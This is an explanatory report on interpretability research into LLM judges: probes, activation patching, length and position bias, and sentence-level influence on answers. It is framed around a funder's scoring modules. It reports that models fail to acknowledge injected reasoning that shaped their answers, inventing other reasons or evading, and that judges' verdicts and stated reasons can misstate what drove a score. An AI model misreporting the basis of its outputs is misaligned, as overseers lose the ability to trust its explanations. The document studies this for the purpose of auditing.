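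The evaluator also raises the question of whether separate scores measure different things. In Gemma-3-12B, any two of the tasks shared about half or more of the model parts they used, even tasks as different as checking grammar and choosing the better of two answers. If feasibility and novelty also pass through the same evaluator, their scores might both reflect a general impression of quality. But shared parts don't prove this, since a calculator uses the same circuits for every sum and still gets different answers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that models represent criteria separately. In Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, a small number of internal features distinguished good summaries from bad ones, and these features differed between criteria.

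### Reading a judgement before the verdict

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied where in the network a verdict forms, using 64 open models as judges. In 41 of them, they copied activations from a contrasting case into one layer at a time to find the earliest layer at which this reliably reversed the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the network, which would be about layer 46 in an 80-layer model. The verdict became readable only at about 91%.

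The 0.58 figure is approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths on a small sample, and the decision may form gradually over several layers. The figure is also specific to choosing between two answers. When a judge scored a single answer against a rubric, as the funder's modules do, the decision formed much later, at 0.9 to 1.0 of the depth.

They also trained probes, small classifiers that used each judge's activations to predict which answer people preferred. Training the probes didn't change the judge. Across 50 judges and eight benchmarks, the probes agreed with people 69.4% of the time and the judges' verdicts agreed 57.7% of the time, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Part of the gap came from judges favouring an answer because of its position. When the researchers averaged each judge's verdicts over both answer orders, the gap shrank to 7 points.

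The gain was largest on benchmarks where the length of the answers was a strong clue to the human preference. This table shows six of the eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Correct from length alone | Verdict | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 84.0% | 22 points |
| LLMBar | 80% | 48.3% | 75.8% | 28 points |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 73.9% | 11 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 62.3% | 6 points |
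| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.0% | 2 points |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 1 point |

Across all eight, the rank correlation between the length clue and the gain was 0.90. The adversarial part of LLMBar explains why. Its designers made the worse answer look better, which misleads judges that prefer long, polished answers. A probe trained on human labels can learn to favor shorter answers there.

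Length explains only part of the probes' accuracy. Mukherjee and Sitaram's best probe reached 84.6% on LLMBar, and it still reached 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels reached 50.7%, about the same as guessing. The judges' activations therefore contained information about which answer was better that their verdicts didn't reflect.

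On two datasets where judges scored single answers against a rubric, the probes did no better than the judges' reported scores. This setup is closer to the funder's system, but each dataset had only 80 human scores. Haldar and colleagues found that, for summaries, probes usually agreed with experts better than the judges' reported scores did, even though those judges also applied one criterion at a time. It is still unclear how often a judge's activations contain a better score than the one it reports.

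### What a probe proves

A probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model used it. Suppose the funder trains a probe on its novelty module to predict whether an applicant works at a famous university. The probe would probably succeed, since the university's name is in the proposal, but the novelty score might not depend on the university. Likewise, a probe that predicts experts' novelty ratings wouldn't show that the module based its score on novelty.

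The probe learns from human labels which combination of activations to look for, so its success is partly due to those labels rather than to the judge. The test with shuffled labels rules out the possibility that a probe would do well on any labels, but it can't show that the judge combines the information the way the probe does.

Changing the activations provides stronger evidence. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed a pattern that represents length, the judges' preference for longer answers disappeared (the measured preference went from 0.41 to −0.11). This suggests that the pattern had been affecting the verdicts. However, the judges' agreement with people didn't improve, so removing the pattern didn't make them use the better information they contained.

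Mukherjee and Sitaram claim only that a probe can read the human preference from the activations and that changing the activations can change the verdict. They leave open whether the judges used the information that the probes read. Across judges, how early a verdict could be changed was almost unrelated to how much the probe gained, with a correlation of 0.06.

### How a score can decide a case and misstate its origin

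A step of written reasoning can affect the outcome without showing what produced it, as can a score chosen to fit a verdict. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual sentences affect a model's answers to hard mathematics problems. The model continued 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. The study then compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those the model gave when it wrote something different in its place. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than those that did calculations, possibly because earlier sentences had already determined which calculations would follow.

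This method finds the sentences that influence an answer, but it doesn't test whether they reflect the model's actual reasons. A feasibility module might recognise a famous university, write that the team has the necessary experience, and then give a higher score because of that sentence. The method of Bogdan and colleagues would correctly identify the sentence as important, but a reader would still get the wrong idea of why the module wrote it.

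*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. The researchers add reasoning to a model's private notes, so they know one cause of its answer. They then ask the model why it left out something it would normally mention, and another model classifies the reply as admitting the influence, inventing a different reason or evading the question. As the title indicates, the added reasoning shaped the answers, but the models didn't acknowledge it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that when a model gives a plausible reason for a decision, this shows only that it can produce plausible reasons.

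Some of the numbers a model states have a traceable origin. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined how Gemma 3 27B produces a number for its confidence in an answer. Experiments that changed and restored the model's activations suggested that it stores information about its confidence just after it gives the answer, then retrieves that information when it states the number. This may be only one of several mechanisms. The funder has no comparable evidence about how its modules produce a feasibility score.

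More than one factor can also contribute to a score. Suppose the funder replaces the applicant's university, and every other clue to it, with details of an unknown university, and the feasibility score falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Most of the score may still come from a sound assessment of the budget and the team. But the university changed the decision, because S would have been 0.58 without its influence, just below the threshold. The funder's record still attributes the whole 0.8 to feasibility.
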